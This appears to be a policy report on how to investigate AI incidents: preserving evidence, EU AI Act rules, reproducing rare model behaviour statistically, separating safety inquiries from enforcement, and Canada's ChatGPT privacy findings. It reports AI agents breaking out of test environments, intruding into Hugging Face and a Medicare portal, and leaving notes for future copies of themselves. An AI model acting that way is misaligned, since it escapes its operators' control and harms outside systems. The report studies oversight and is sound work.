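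### What an AI inquiry must secure

An AI developer may replace a model, reset a test environment and delete its logs within days as part of its routine work, whereas investigators of an aircraft crash can often return to the wreckage months later.

| Evidence | What to secure | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Every action, tool call and network connection, with the times and any recorded reasoning | Investigators can reconstruct the sequence of events and compare it with the victim's logs |
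| Prompts | The user's request, hidden instructions from the developer, and any web pages, files or messages that the system read | One of them may have told the system to take the harmful action |
| Model | The exact weights, the settings that control randomness, and any separate safety filters | A later version with the same public name may behave differently |
| Test environment | Software, permissions, network rules, saved credentials and the scoring method | A different configuration may remove the flaw or the incentive that led to the behaviour |
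| Staff messages | Chats, alerts, meeting notes and earlier reports of similar behaviour | They show what employees knew, when they knew it and what they decided |

Staff messages were particularly valuable in the Cruise case. An engineer reported the car's second movement on Slack at 3:45 am, hours before the first briefing. In later interviews and messages, some employees said they had heard that colleagues were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. But even detailed records have gaps. Cruise's incident database recorded who had opened it but not whether they had looked at particular photographs.

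The most specific American guidance on AI evidence is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to the NSA, the agencies released it on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for advanced AI. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

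In a control incident, an agent's "significant uninstructed actions" compromise its operator's explicit or implicit controls. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. So if an agent attacks a company because a hacker hid an instruction in a web page, the attack is not primarily a control incident.

A control near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent finds a way out of its test environment and a monitor stops it just before it leaves, that would probably be a near-miss. If the agent gets out but harms nobody, that may already be a control incident. Investigators would need much the same evidence in both cases.

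To apply these definitions, investigators need the operator's instructions and everything else the agent read. Otherwise they cannot rule out a hidden command from an attacker. They also need the written rules for the test, because without them an operator could later claim that the agent had permission to do what it did, or that it had broken a rule nobody had stated.

One of the ten practices covers collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. According to Hoefer, the guidance asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agents did and look for the root cause. Hoefer also warns that a candid report could help a prosecutor or someone suing the company, which gives developers a reason to write less down.

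Some other practices could destroy evidence if developers apply them carelessly. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible and ways to terminate an agent quickly. Both are sensible for containment, but a developer that deletes a temporary machine may also delete the agent's files and the contents of its memory. Developers should send logs to separate storage throughout a test and, if it is safe, save a copy of the machine before shutting it down.

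These methods are still developing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2026) listed monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. Regulators should therefore specify what they want a company to preserve instead of asking it to follow "industry standards".

### The ban on altering an AI system

The EU AI Act has a binding rule on preserving evidence, but only for high-risk systems. Article 73(6), reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, requires a provider to investigate a serious incident without delay. The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but it does not need their permission.

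The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, interprets "altering" broadly to include software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes to the components involved. Overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools or changing log files may also count. A change qualifies if it could make it harder to assess the system or reconstruct what happened.

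If the hospital agent counted as a high-risk system, the company would face a difficult choice. It should immediately stop the agent from cancelling scans, but the obvious way to do that is to reverse the update, which investigators need to examine. The best solution is to disconnect the agent, notify the authorities, copy the whole system and then reverse the update. If patients would be in danger while the company made the copy, it should fix the agent first and record every change.

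The ban in Article 73(6) applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as certain AI products for recruitment or credit scoring. It would not have covered OpenAI's models merely because they were powerful, since Article 55 sets separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, so investigators should check whether those rules apply yet to the system in question. If Article 73(6) does not apply, a preservation demand under another law can impose a similar restriction.

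The Act also affects the order of the technical work. Authorities that supervise high-risk systems can get full access, including remotely, to documentation and to the data a provider used for training and testing. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after they have exhausted other tests and audits or found them insufficient. A joint team that expects to need the code should therefore record what it tried first and why that was not enough.

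### Reproducing a rare behaviour

An AI model can respond differently to the same prompt because its developer normally builds some randomness into how it generates words and actions. Investigators who repeat a test and see nothing unusual have therefore learned very little.

Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment once in every 1,000 independent runs on average. The chance that it behaves normally in one run is 0.999, so the chance of seeing at least one breakout in n runs is 1 − 0.999^n. This gives:

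- about 63% for 1,000 runs;
- about 95% for 3,000 runs;
- about 99% for 4,600 runs.

The calculation is a good argument for testing together. If three regulators each did 1,000 runs without sharing the results, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one saw the breakout and at least one did not. They might then publish contradictory statements about the same model. If they pooled their 3,000 runs, they would have a 95% chance of seeing it and one set of results to explain.

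Repeating a test many times takes a lot of computing time when the task is long. If each run takes 12 hours, 3,000 runs would take about four years one after another, or five days with 300 copies running at once. The regulators would probably need the developer's computers to run that many at once, so independent specialists should check the settings and receive the results directly.

Investigators can save time by restarting from a point just before the harmful action. Suppose the model reaches a weak spot in its environment in one run out of 100, and exploits it in one out of ten of those cases. The overall rate is one in 1,000, but if investigators have saved the state of the system at the weak spot, they need only 29 runs from there for a 95% chance of seeing the model exploit it. These shorter runs show how the model behaves once it reaches the weak spot, but not how often it gets there.

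The runs must also be independent. If the software starts each one with the same random number and the same settings, it may produce the same result 3,000 times. Runs are also not independent if the agent can read notes from earlier ones. This could matter in the OpenAI case, because one agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself. Investigators might need one set of runs with the notes and one without.

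The rebuilt environment must closely match the original, including any security flaws that have since been fixed. For the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators would also need a replica of the systems that OpenAI's models attacked, cut off from the internet so that a repeat of the attack could not harm anyone. But a model might recognise that the replica is artificial and behave differently, so investigators should publish any known differences from the original along with the results.

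If 3,000 runs produce no breakout, investigators can be 95% confident that the rate under those conditions is below about one in 1,000. That may not be reassuring for a widely used product, because even at a rate of one in 10,000, an agent that carries out a million tasks would break out about 100 times.

The same calculation applies to a company's claim that it has fixed the problem. If the original rate was one in 1,000 and the fix did nothing, 3,000 runs would still have a 5% chance of producing no breakouts. If the fix only halved the rate, the chance would be 22%. Regulators should therefore agree on the number of runs and what would count as success before the company tests its fix.

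## Keeping the safety inquiry apart from punishment

Repeated tests can show how often a model misbehaves, but only the people who built and ran it can explain why they gave it certain permissions, what warnings they saw and why they carried on. A safety investigator needs frank answers to these questions, but Hoefer warns that the same answers would help a prosecutor, a regulator or an injured person's lawyer.

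Suppose an engineer saw the hospital agent cancel urgent scans in a trial a week before the update, and told a manager, who did nothing. A safety investigator could use the engineer's account to recommend a better way to handle warnings, but a claimant could use it as strong evidence of negligence. The company's lawyers would therefore probably advise the engineer to say as little as possible, and the next company might repeat the mistake.

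### How aviation law protects safety evidence

Because prevention is the sole purpose of an investigation under Annex 13, states must keep it separate from proceedings that assign blame. The annex also restricts the use of certain records for any other purpose, including:

- cockpit voice and image recordings, and their transcripts;
- statements that investigators take from witnesses;
- communications between people who were operating the aircraft;
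- medical and private information;
- the investigators' analysis and opinions, and drafts of their final report.

A state may release these records only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and later ones. These records do not include raw readings from the flight data recorder, such as speed and altitude, although other aviation rules limit the use of those readings.

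After a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015 and killed 11 people, the police asked England's High Court for material that the accident investigators held. In 2016 the court let them have film from a cockpit camera. It refused them the pilot's statements to the investigators, because disclosure could have deterred witnesses in later inquiries, and the investigators' test results, because the police could commission their own tests.

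American law is more specific. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), no part of an NTSB report may serve as evidence in a civil action for damages over the accident. The NTSB's regulations apply this rule to the report containing the Board's conclusions, including the probable cause, but not to its investigators' factual reports, which remain admissible. NTSB staff may testify about facts but may not give opinions on the cause.

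For example, NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* traces the loss of the Boeing 737's door panel in January 2024 to four bolts that were missing when the airline received the aircraft. A passenger suing Boeing could use the investigators' photographs and measurements but would need an independent expert to argue what caused the accident. The statute bars the report only from damages suits, so it does not by itself keep the report out of a criminal trial.

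Legal rules were not enough to reassure witnesses in that case. In March 2024 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that public attention to the names of front-line Boeing workers could discourage them from talking. She had instructed her staff to protect the workers' identities.

### Who goes first if there may have been a crime

An NTSB accident investigation normally has priority over other federal agencies' investigations. Under 49 U.S.C. 1131, the Board must give up that priority to the FBI if the US Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, determines that the circumstances reasonably indicate an intentional criminal act. Even serious negligence does not meet that standard. The Board may continue its own investigation after giving up priority. If a federal law enforcement agency only suspects an intentional criminal act, the Board keeps priority but must help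 preserve the evidence.

Congress added the FBI rule in 2000, after friction between the FBI and the NTSB over TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996. The FBI spent 16 months looking for evidence of a bomb or missile. The NTSB eventually traced the explosion to fuel vapour in a tank.

In the EU, safety investigators and judicial authorities have to agree on terms before any accident happens. Article 12 of Regulation 996/2010 requires advance arrangements on access to the site, preservation of evidence, regular briefings, exchange of information, appropriate use of safety information and ways to resolve conflicts. It also sets some rules of its own:

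- The safety investigator keeps custody of the flight recorders and physical evidence when a judicial investigation opens.
- If a test could alter or destroy evidence, the judicial authority must normally agree to it first. If it has not agreed within two weeks, the safety investigator carries out the test anyway.
- If the judicial authority seizes evidence, the safety investigator still has immediate and unlimited access to it.
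- If safety investigators suspect sabotage or another unlawful act, they must immediately inform the competent authorities and share relevant information, subject to the protections for statements and recordings.

### The two investigations of flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Ukraine was responsible for the safety investigation because the crash happened on its territory. It delegated the work to the Netherlands because most of the victims were Dutch, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine, Netherlands sign memo on inquiry into MH17 crash*. This also meant Ukraine did not have to judge its own decision to leave the airspace open.

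The Dutch Safety Board ran the safety investigation. Police and prosecutors from Australia, Belgium, Malaysia, the Netherlands and Ukraine formed a separate Joint Investigation Team. Its aim was "bringing the perpetrators to justice", according to a text published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications service.

Dutch law generally prevents courts from using statements made to the Safety Board, or the Board's own documents, as evidence in criminal cases. The criminal team therefore had to question its own witnesses and commission its own expert reports. Both inquiries could use physical evidence. The Safety Board rebuilt part of the aircraft at a Dutch air base, and the trial judges inspected the reconstruction in 2021.

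The Safety Board reported on 13 October 2015, 15 months after the crash. It found that a Buk anti-aircraft missile had brought down the aircraft, but did not say who had fired it. It also found that Ukraine had had enough reason to close the airspace, and recommended better ways for states and airlines to assess the risk of flying over conflict zones.

The criminal team took that question further, reporting in September 2016 that the Buk had come from Russia and that the launch site was in militant-controlled territory, according to UNIAN's *Ukraine, the Netherlands sign deal on MH17 probe jurisdiction*. The five countries chose to concentrate the prosecutions in the Netherlands, as recorded in a treaty published by Overheid.nl (2018). The *Agreement between the Netherlands and Ukraine*, concluded in July 2017, also covered extradition, participation by video link and the enforcement of prison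 sentences. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence of murder and acquitted a fourth.

Airlines would have waited another seven years for the safety lessons if the Safety Board had held its report until the verdict. Keeping the two inquiries separate meant duplicating some work, but it was easier because they needed largely different witnesses. The Safety Board asked aviation officials and airlines why aircraft were still flying over a war zone, while the criminal team looked for people who had seen, moved or ordered the missile launcher.

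### Why separation is harder for AI

Safety and enforcement investigations of an AI incident have the same main witnesses, the engineers who designed the test, set the model's permissions and read its alerts. Logs are easier to share than wreckage, because each investigation can have an identical copy. But if an enforcement investigator questions an engineer first, the engineer may come to the safety interview with a lawyer and a prepared statement.

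The public authorities known to be examining the Hugging Face intrusion all enforce laws. The closest thing to a safety investigation was voluntary. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that OpenAI allowed METR, an independent AI evaluator, to investigate. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara, says that voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. No statute keeps METR's conclusions out of a damages suit, as one does for the NTSB's, and a state attorney general could try to subpoena METR's interview notes.

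Engineers may fear their employer as much as they fear a prosecutor. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. According to the Associated Press, one of them, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the firings as a warning about self-regulation. Whatever the reason for them, other employees may now hesitate to talk to outside investigators. Keeping their statements out of court would not protect their jobs, so an AI safety body would also need a way to stop retaliation.

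The American rule on FBI priority would also be difficult to apply, because a break-in by an AI agent looks like an ordinary crime until someone finds out who or what was behind it. Under a similar rule, the FBI might have taken priority in investigating the Hugging Face intrusion straight away, before OpenAI's announcement five days later made an intentional crime seem much less likely. The main US hacking law requires intentional access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta argue that no clear responsible party can be found when an AI system acts by itself.

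A rule for AI should therefore include a way to return priority to the safety body once investigators have ruled out a human attacker. The EU's advance arrangements would be easier to copy. An AI safety body and the prosecutors could agree now on who copies the logs, who interviews the engineers first and how quickly each must respond to the other. If a company deletes data within days, two weeks would be too long to wait for permission to copy it, so both sides could agree that either may do so immediately.

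### The case for protected reports

GovAI recommends that governments test "safe harbor arrangements" to encourage candid, early reports. A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets set conditions, such as reporting within a few days. GovAI would combine this with stricter rules that make reporting near misses mandatory, cover incidents during training and internal use, and provide for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.

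Voluntary disclosure matters because current reporting duties are narrow. Californian officials said the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI. In another incident, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox, as Fischer and Presta recount. It later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings until it had completed its internal investigation. Fear of liability may not have caused this delay, but companies would have less reason to wait if reporting early did not increase their legal risk.

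Data breaches provide better evidence. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed people who respond to breaches. They found that lawyers often discouraged forensic firms from writing down their findings or recommendations, because a court might order the company to hand them over. This made it harder for companies to learn from their own breaches.

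Aviation rules require people to report incidents and protect those who do. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, authorities generally may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only from a report, although criminal law still applies. The protection does not cover people who acted wilfully or seriously disregarded an obvious risk. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for reports under Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Legislators have some time to consider it because, according to ComplexDiscovery, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

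Regulation 376/2014 requires authorities to remove identifying details from aviation reports, which would be hard to copy for AI. Removing them is feasible when thousands of pilots and mechanics send reports. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so a description of the test or the target could be enough to identify the developer. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends broad categories that each contain enough reports to protect privacy. With so few developers, those categories might have to be too broad to show what went wrong.

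The US government has sent mixed signals on punishment. In October 2026 its AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). In November the task force recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). That recommendation was for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, so it would more clearly help a victim such as Hugging Face than a developer such as OpenAI.

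Existing protection may also lapse, because the US law on sharing cybersecurity information was due to expire in December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The Justice Department said in guidance issued on 3 December that it would investigate and prosecute AI misconduct, and that companies should be ready to explain their tools to prosecutors (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A developer deciding this month whether to report an incident would have little assurance about how prosecutors might use its account.

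A state could start on a smaller scale. Utah exempts some AI companies from rules while it supervises their products. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework by Michelle Sipics of the Aspen Policy Academy, under which the state would investigate incidents involving those products to find root causes, and participating companies would pledge to publish the findings. Utah could make the pledge a condition of the exemption.

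### The case against

People harmed by AI already struggle to prove their cases. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) describe claims that end in settlement or dismissal because the decisive facts are in proprietary models, platform logs and protected databases. A broad safe harbour would keep more evidence from claimants. The family of a patient who died after the hospital agent cancelled a scan might learn from a published report that the company had ignored a warning, but be unable to use that finding in court.

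Aviation law reduces this unfairness in a way that AI law does not. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must pay compensation for a passenger's death in an accident on an international flight, without proof of fault, up to 151,880 special drawing rights, or about $200,000. Families therefore need evidence of fault less often, so keeping the safety report out of court harms them less. Airlines also need licences, and regulators can ground their aircraft. If legislators gave AI developers the same protection without comparable duties, they would be copying only the part of the system that favours companies.

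Protecting voluntary reports can also help companies avoid accountability. A company that expected an investigation could put its most damaging documents into a report and then argue that nobody else may use them. It could also describe a deliberate decision to skip a safety test as an honest mistake. If the report stayed confidential, voters and customers could not judge whether the company or its regulator had acted responsibly.

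These objections are strong against protecting everything in a report, but weaker against protecting what an engineer says in an interview, because without protection the engineer might not have said it to anyone.

### Protecting statements but not logs

The best compromise is to protect information that exists only because someone agreed to be candid, and to leave all other evidence available. The Shoreham decision drew a similar line between the pilot's statements and the cockpit film. For an AI incident, it could work as follows:

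| Evidence | Suggested treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with safety investigators | No use against the witness, or against the company in a damages suit | Witnesses speak more freely |
| Logs, prompts, model versions and test settings | Available to any authority or court with the power to demand them | They exist whether or not anyone cooperates |
| The model's recorded reasoning | Same as other logs | Legal protection cannot make a model more candid |
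| Staff messages from before the inquiry | Available in the usual way | Staff wrote them for their work, not for investigators |
| The safety body's final report | Published, but not admissible to prove liability | The public learns the cause, and claimants can still use the underlying facts |
| Deliberately false statements | No protection | Candour is the reason for the protection |

Companies would probably dispute the treatment of staff messages, citing the protection that aviation law gives cockpit conversations. But airlines record those conversations mainly so that investigators can use them after an accident, whereas engineers use workplace chat every day to do their jobs. In the Cruise case, such messages helped establish what employees knew before they briefed regulators. Cruise's criminal fine for a false report also illustrates why protection should not cover lies.

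Leads are a harder problem. If an engineer tells a safety investigator which log contains the warning, an enforcement investigator who hears about the interview will know where to look. A rule that protects only the engineer's statements would still let the enforcement investigator use the log. Extending the rule to leads would protect the engineer better, but prosecutors might then have to prove that they found every piece of evidence independently. In 1990, a US appeals court set aside Oliver North's Iran-Contra convictions, partly because witnesses might have drawn on his immunised testimony to Congress.

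For AI, it would be simpler to protect only what witnesses say and to keep the safety and enforcement teams apart. The enforcement team should send its own broad demand for logs before the safety interviews begin, so that the demand does not depend on anything a witness says in them. Each team should have its own staff and files, and the safety team should pass on a witness's statement only if there is an immediate danger to people.

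This compromise works only if the developer keeps its logs. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence companies must keep. If a developer could delete its logs and then give protected interviews, claimants and prosecutors would have almost nothing to use. A duty to preserve evidence should therefore take effect before any protection for witnesses. A company that breaches this duty should lose the benefit of that protection, but its engineers should remain protected.

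## Writing findings under different laws

Authorities that gather evidence together still have to decide separately what it proves, because each must apply its own law. On 6 May 2026, four Canadian privacy regulators published a single report on OpenAI's ChatGPT that contained three different outcomes. All four found that OpenAI had broken the law when it trained two early models, but they disagreed about whether the company had since fixed the problem.

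### How the four offices investigated ChatGPT

In April 2023 Canada's federal privacy office opened an investigation after someone complained that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their personal information without consent. A month later it closed that complaint, and the federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta offices each opened a new case under their own statutes. They investigated jointly to pool expertise and avoid duplicating work, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The investigation covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that powered ChatGPT at the time.

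The offices used four sources of evidence:

- written submissions from OpenAI's lawyers, including the results of the company's own tests of its safeguards;
- interviews with several OpenAI employees, in San Francisco, online and at the federal office in Gatineau;
- their own tests of ChatGPT in the federal office's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024;
- press articles and published research, which they used for context but not to support findings.

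OpenAI refused to let the offices examine its systems, citing security, confidentiality and operational reasons. In their own tests, investigators could therefore see only what an ordinary user sees. They learned, for example, that ChatGPT wrongly linked an academic to a research project and repeated the claim when they asked it to confirm. They could not see what was in the training data or how well OpenAI had filtered it.

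The offices worked around this by relying on OpenAI's admissions that its training data included personal information and that it had not screened out social media or websites aimed at children. They concluded that the data must have included sensitive details, such as people's illnesses and political beliefs. The inference is sound, but it does not show how many people were affected.

The lack of access is a bigger problem for judging OpenAI's improvements. After the offices sent OpenAI their preliminary findings, the company told them about a new tool that masks names, phone numbers and other identifying details before training. OpenAI reported that the tool found 98–99% of personal details in a public benchmark, after the company fine-tuned it on a small part of that benchmark. Even if the tool did equally well on real training data, it would miss 10 to 20 million of every billion details.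 The federal office accepted OpenAI's results, and the tool became one of its main reasons for treating the complaint as conditionally resolved.

The offices' public summaries describe OpenAI's improvements differently. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* presents them as facts. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) gives almost the same summary, but says that OpenAI "has indicated" that it made these changes. Alberta's wording is more accurate because the offices could not inspect the systems themselves.

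OpenAI also disputed the offices' right to investigate. It argued that Canadian law could not apply before it released ChatGPT there in November 2022, because it had no staff or premises in the country. The offices replied that it had already collected Canadians' information to build the product. OpenAI separately argued that British Columbia's office could not have jurisdiction alongside the federal office, because the province's statute does not apply where the federal one does. The British Columbia office answered that a federal order exempts activity within the province from the federal law, and that the province's appeal court had recently confirmed the office's jurisdiction in a joint investigation. Respondents may use overlapping laws against a joint inquiry in this way, so each authority should explain its own jurisdiction in the report, even if the others have explained theirs.

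### Seven issues and four sets of conclusions

The Canadian offices call a complaint "well-founded" if they find a breach. The complaint is "conditionally resolved" if the office considers the company's promised measures sufficient, and "unresolved" if it does not. The table shows each office's conclusion on each issue.

| Issue | Federal office | British Columbia | Alberta | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
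| Appropriate purposes | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | Breach, conditionally resolved |
| Consent | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach, unresolved | Breach, unresolved | Breach, unresolved |
| Openness | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | No finding |
| Accuracy | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach for some uses only | Breach | No finding |
| Access, correction and deletion | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | Breach, conditionally resolved |
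| Retention | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | Breach, unresolved |
| Accountability | Breach, conditionally resolved | Breach | Breach | Breach, conditionally resolved |

On the first issue, all four offices accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but they found a breach because OpenAI had collected far more personal information from websites and licensed sources than it needed. British Columbia and Alberta gave a separate outcome only for consent. On the other issues, they found breaches but did not say whether OpenAI had resolved them, although the federal summary describes the whole complaint as unresolved in both provinces.

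The official documents differ on whether Quebec's regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information (CAI), considered the retention issue resolved. The federal summary lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec, while the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) lists both consent and retention. The full report confirms the overview. OpenAI adopted a retention policy during the investigation, but it wanted to keep old training data as a scientific record without specifically telling users so when it collected their information. The CAI found that this still broke the law. A company that read only the federal summary could wrongly conclude that Quebec had no outstanding objection to OpenAI's retention practices.

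Quebec's regulator, the CAI, made no finding on two issues, but this does not clear OpenAI. Quebec's accuracy rule applies when an organisation uses information to make a decision about someone, and the CAI had no evidence that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information in this way. British Columbia's rule is also narrow, so its office found a breach only where someone had used ChatGPT's answers to make a decision about the person concerned or had disclosed those answers to another organisation. Alberta and the federal office had broader rules, so they could criticise the inaccuracy more generally.

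The offices' tests had focused on what users saw, which was enough for the broader rules but not for Quebec's. So before a joint team collects evidence, each authority should list the facts its own law requires. With the hospital agent that cancelled urgent scans, one regulator might need to know whether the agent made the decision itself, and another only that a patient missed a scan.

### Why the offices disagreed about consent

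According to OpenAI, more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites. The company argued that it had people's implied consent to use what they or others had posted there. All of the offices rejected this argument for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but for different reasons.

Suppose someone described an illness on a patients' forum in 2015, and OpenAI later used the post to train a model:

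- **The federal office** would ask how sensitive the information was and whether the person could reasonably have expected this use. Health information is sensitive, and nobody in 2015 could have foreseen ChatGPT, so OpenAI needed express consent. For newer models, the federal office accepts that implied consent may be enough, because OpenAI now masks identifying details and people know more about how companies train AI.
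- **British Columbia and Alberta** would ask whether the person voluntarily gave the post to OpenAI for training, or whether OpenAI gave notice and a chance to refuse. The person gave the post to the forum, and OpenAI sent no notice. Masking a name later cannot change either answer.
- **Quebec** would ask whether the forum had clearly explained that the post would be public and that others might collect it, including to train AI. It would also expect OpenAI to have checked, and OpenAI could not show that it had.

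The regulators in British Columbia and Alberta therefore concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent" for the scraped data behind its models. But they declined to decide whether its newer models complied. Their reasoning would probably apply to any model OpenAI trained on scraped posts, though they have not formally found this.

The offices also disagreed about a ChatGPT setting labelled "Improve the model for everyone", which let OpenAI train models on users' conversations and was on by default. The federal office accepted that users now know enough about AI training for OpenAI to rely on implied consent. Quebec could not take this approach because, since September 2023, its law has required privacy settings to offer the highest level of confidentiality by default. OpenAI argued that this rule applied to disclosing information to outsiders, not to using it internally.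 The CAI rejected this and added that a model trained on conversations could sometimes reveal parts of them to other users.

Freedom of expression also played a different role in Quebec. The other three offices considered it when they judged whether OpenAI's purposes were appropriate. The CAI treated whether OpenAI had properly informed people as a question of fact, so it had nothing to weigh against freedom of expression.

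In *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*, the legal scholar Teresa Scassa (2026) wrote that the federal office's version of implied consent "moves closer to fantasy". European law lets companies process some personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest and respect certain safeguards. Canada's federal law has no such rule, and Scassa thinks the office stretched implied consent to fill the gap. But Scassa mostly blames the outdated law, and sees value in a negotiated result that probably avoids litigation.

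Scassa also sees the split as a setback for joint investigations, which had helped the four offices develop common interpretations. The law firm MLT Aikins warns in *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI’s ChatGPT* that a company that complies with the federal law may still break a provincial one. Much of the disagreement comes from the statutes, so four separate investigations would probably not have avoided it. But some of it came from the offices' own choices. The federal office accepted OpenAI's safeguards for newer models, which no office had tested, while British Columbia and Alberta declined to judge those models.

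### OpenAI's response and commitments

OpenAI disagreed with the findings and maintained that it complied with the laws in most respects. It nevertheless negotiated with the offices and made several changes. By the time the report came out, it had already retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in July 2024 and April 2025 respectively. It also made new commitments:

- **On publication:** a blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices, which it would promote in the Canadian media.
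- **By 6 August 2026:** a fuller explanation of where its training data comes from. People who use ChatGPT without signing in would also see a notice, before their first message, that OpenAI may use their chats for training and that they should not share sensitive information.
- **By 6 November 2026:** data exports that are easier to read, and clearer advice on how to challenge them. OpenAI would also report on its controls over old training data, and test a safeguard against revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives.
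- **Every three months:** a report to the offices, with evidence, until it had met all the commitments.

These commitments fall well short of the recommendations in the offices' preliminary report. The offices had asked OpenAI to stop collecting training data from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and discussion forums, and to display a permanent, conspicuous warning about sharing sensitive information. They had also asked it to make existing models "untrain" information it had collected without consent, or to show why it could not. The federal office judged that OpenAI's commitments met the intent of its recommendations. None of the commitments changes the default setting that Quebec objected to.

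The federal office may have had a practical reason to settle. Unlike the provincial offices, it can only recommend changes, according to a footnote in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The provinces did not order any changes in the report either, but all three joined in monitoring OpenAI's progress, and Quebec left open the option of issuing orders later.

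The offices also presented the result differently. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation by Canadian privacy regulators into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2026) emphasised that the investigation had led to better protection for Canadians. Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, called OpenAI's apparent lack of attention to privacy "very troubling" and said more work was needed. Both messages fit the findings, but someone who read only one could misunderstand the overall result. Authorities that publish together should attach the same table of conclusions to every press release.

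By early December both deadlines had passed, and none of the offices appears to have announced whether OpenAI had met them. In a separate investigation by British Columbia's office, OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review an order to produce documents related to a mass shooting in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The case does not challenge the ChatGPT findings, but it shows that a company that negotiated in one inquiry may not cooperate in the next.

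### How aviation handles disagreement

Air accident investigators normally publish one report with one account of the causes. Under Annex 13, the state that runs the investigation writes it, but the other participating states have a right to comment:

1. The investigating state sends them a confidential draft.
2. They have 60 days to send significant comments, supported by evidence, unless the states agree on an extension.
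3. The investigating state must either change the report to include the substance of the comments or, if the commenting state wishes, append them.
4. Appended comments may cover only specific technical points on which the states could not agree, and not matters of editing.

The annex also recommends giving the airline and the manufacturer a chance to comment through their own states. The Canadian offices similarly sent OpenAI their preliminary report, and OpenAI's response changed one of their conclusions. Quebec had initially found that OpenAI did not properly tell users that it might train models on their chats. OpenAI pointed to another notice that appeared when people created an account or first opened the app. Quebec then accepted that OpenAI had informed those users, but not people who used the free website without an account.

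Appending comments can work well even when the disagreement is serious. In 1994 a French-built ATR 72 crashed in icy conditions near Roselawn, Indiana, killing all 68 people on board. The NTSB criticised the manufacturer and the French aviation authority. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, strongly disagreed. The NTSB published the BEA's response as a second volume of the report, so readers could compare the two arguments in one place.

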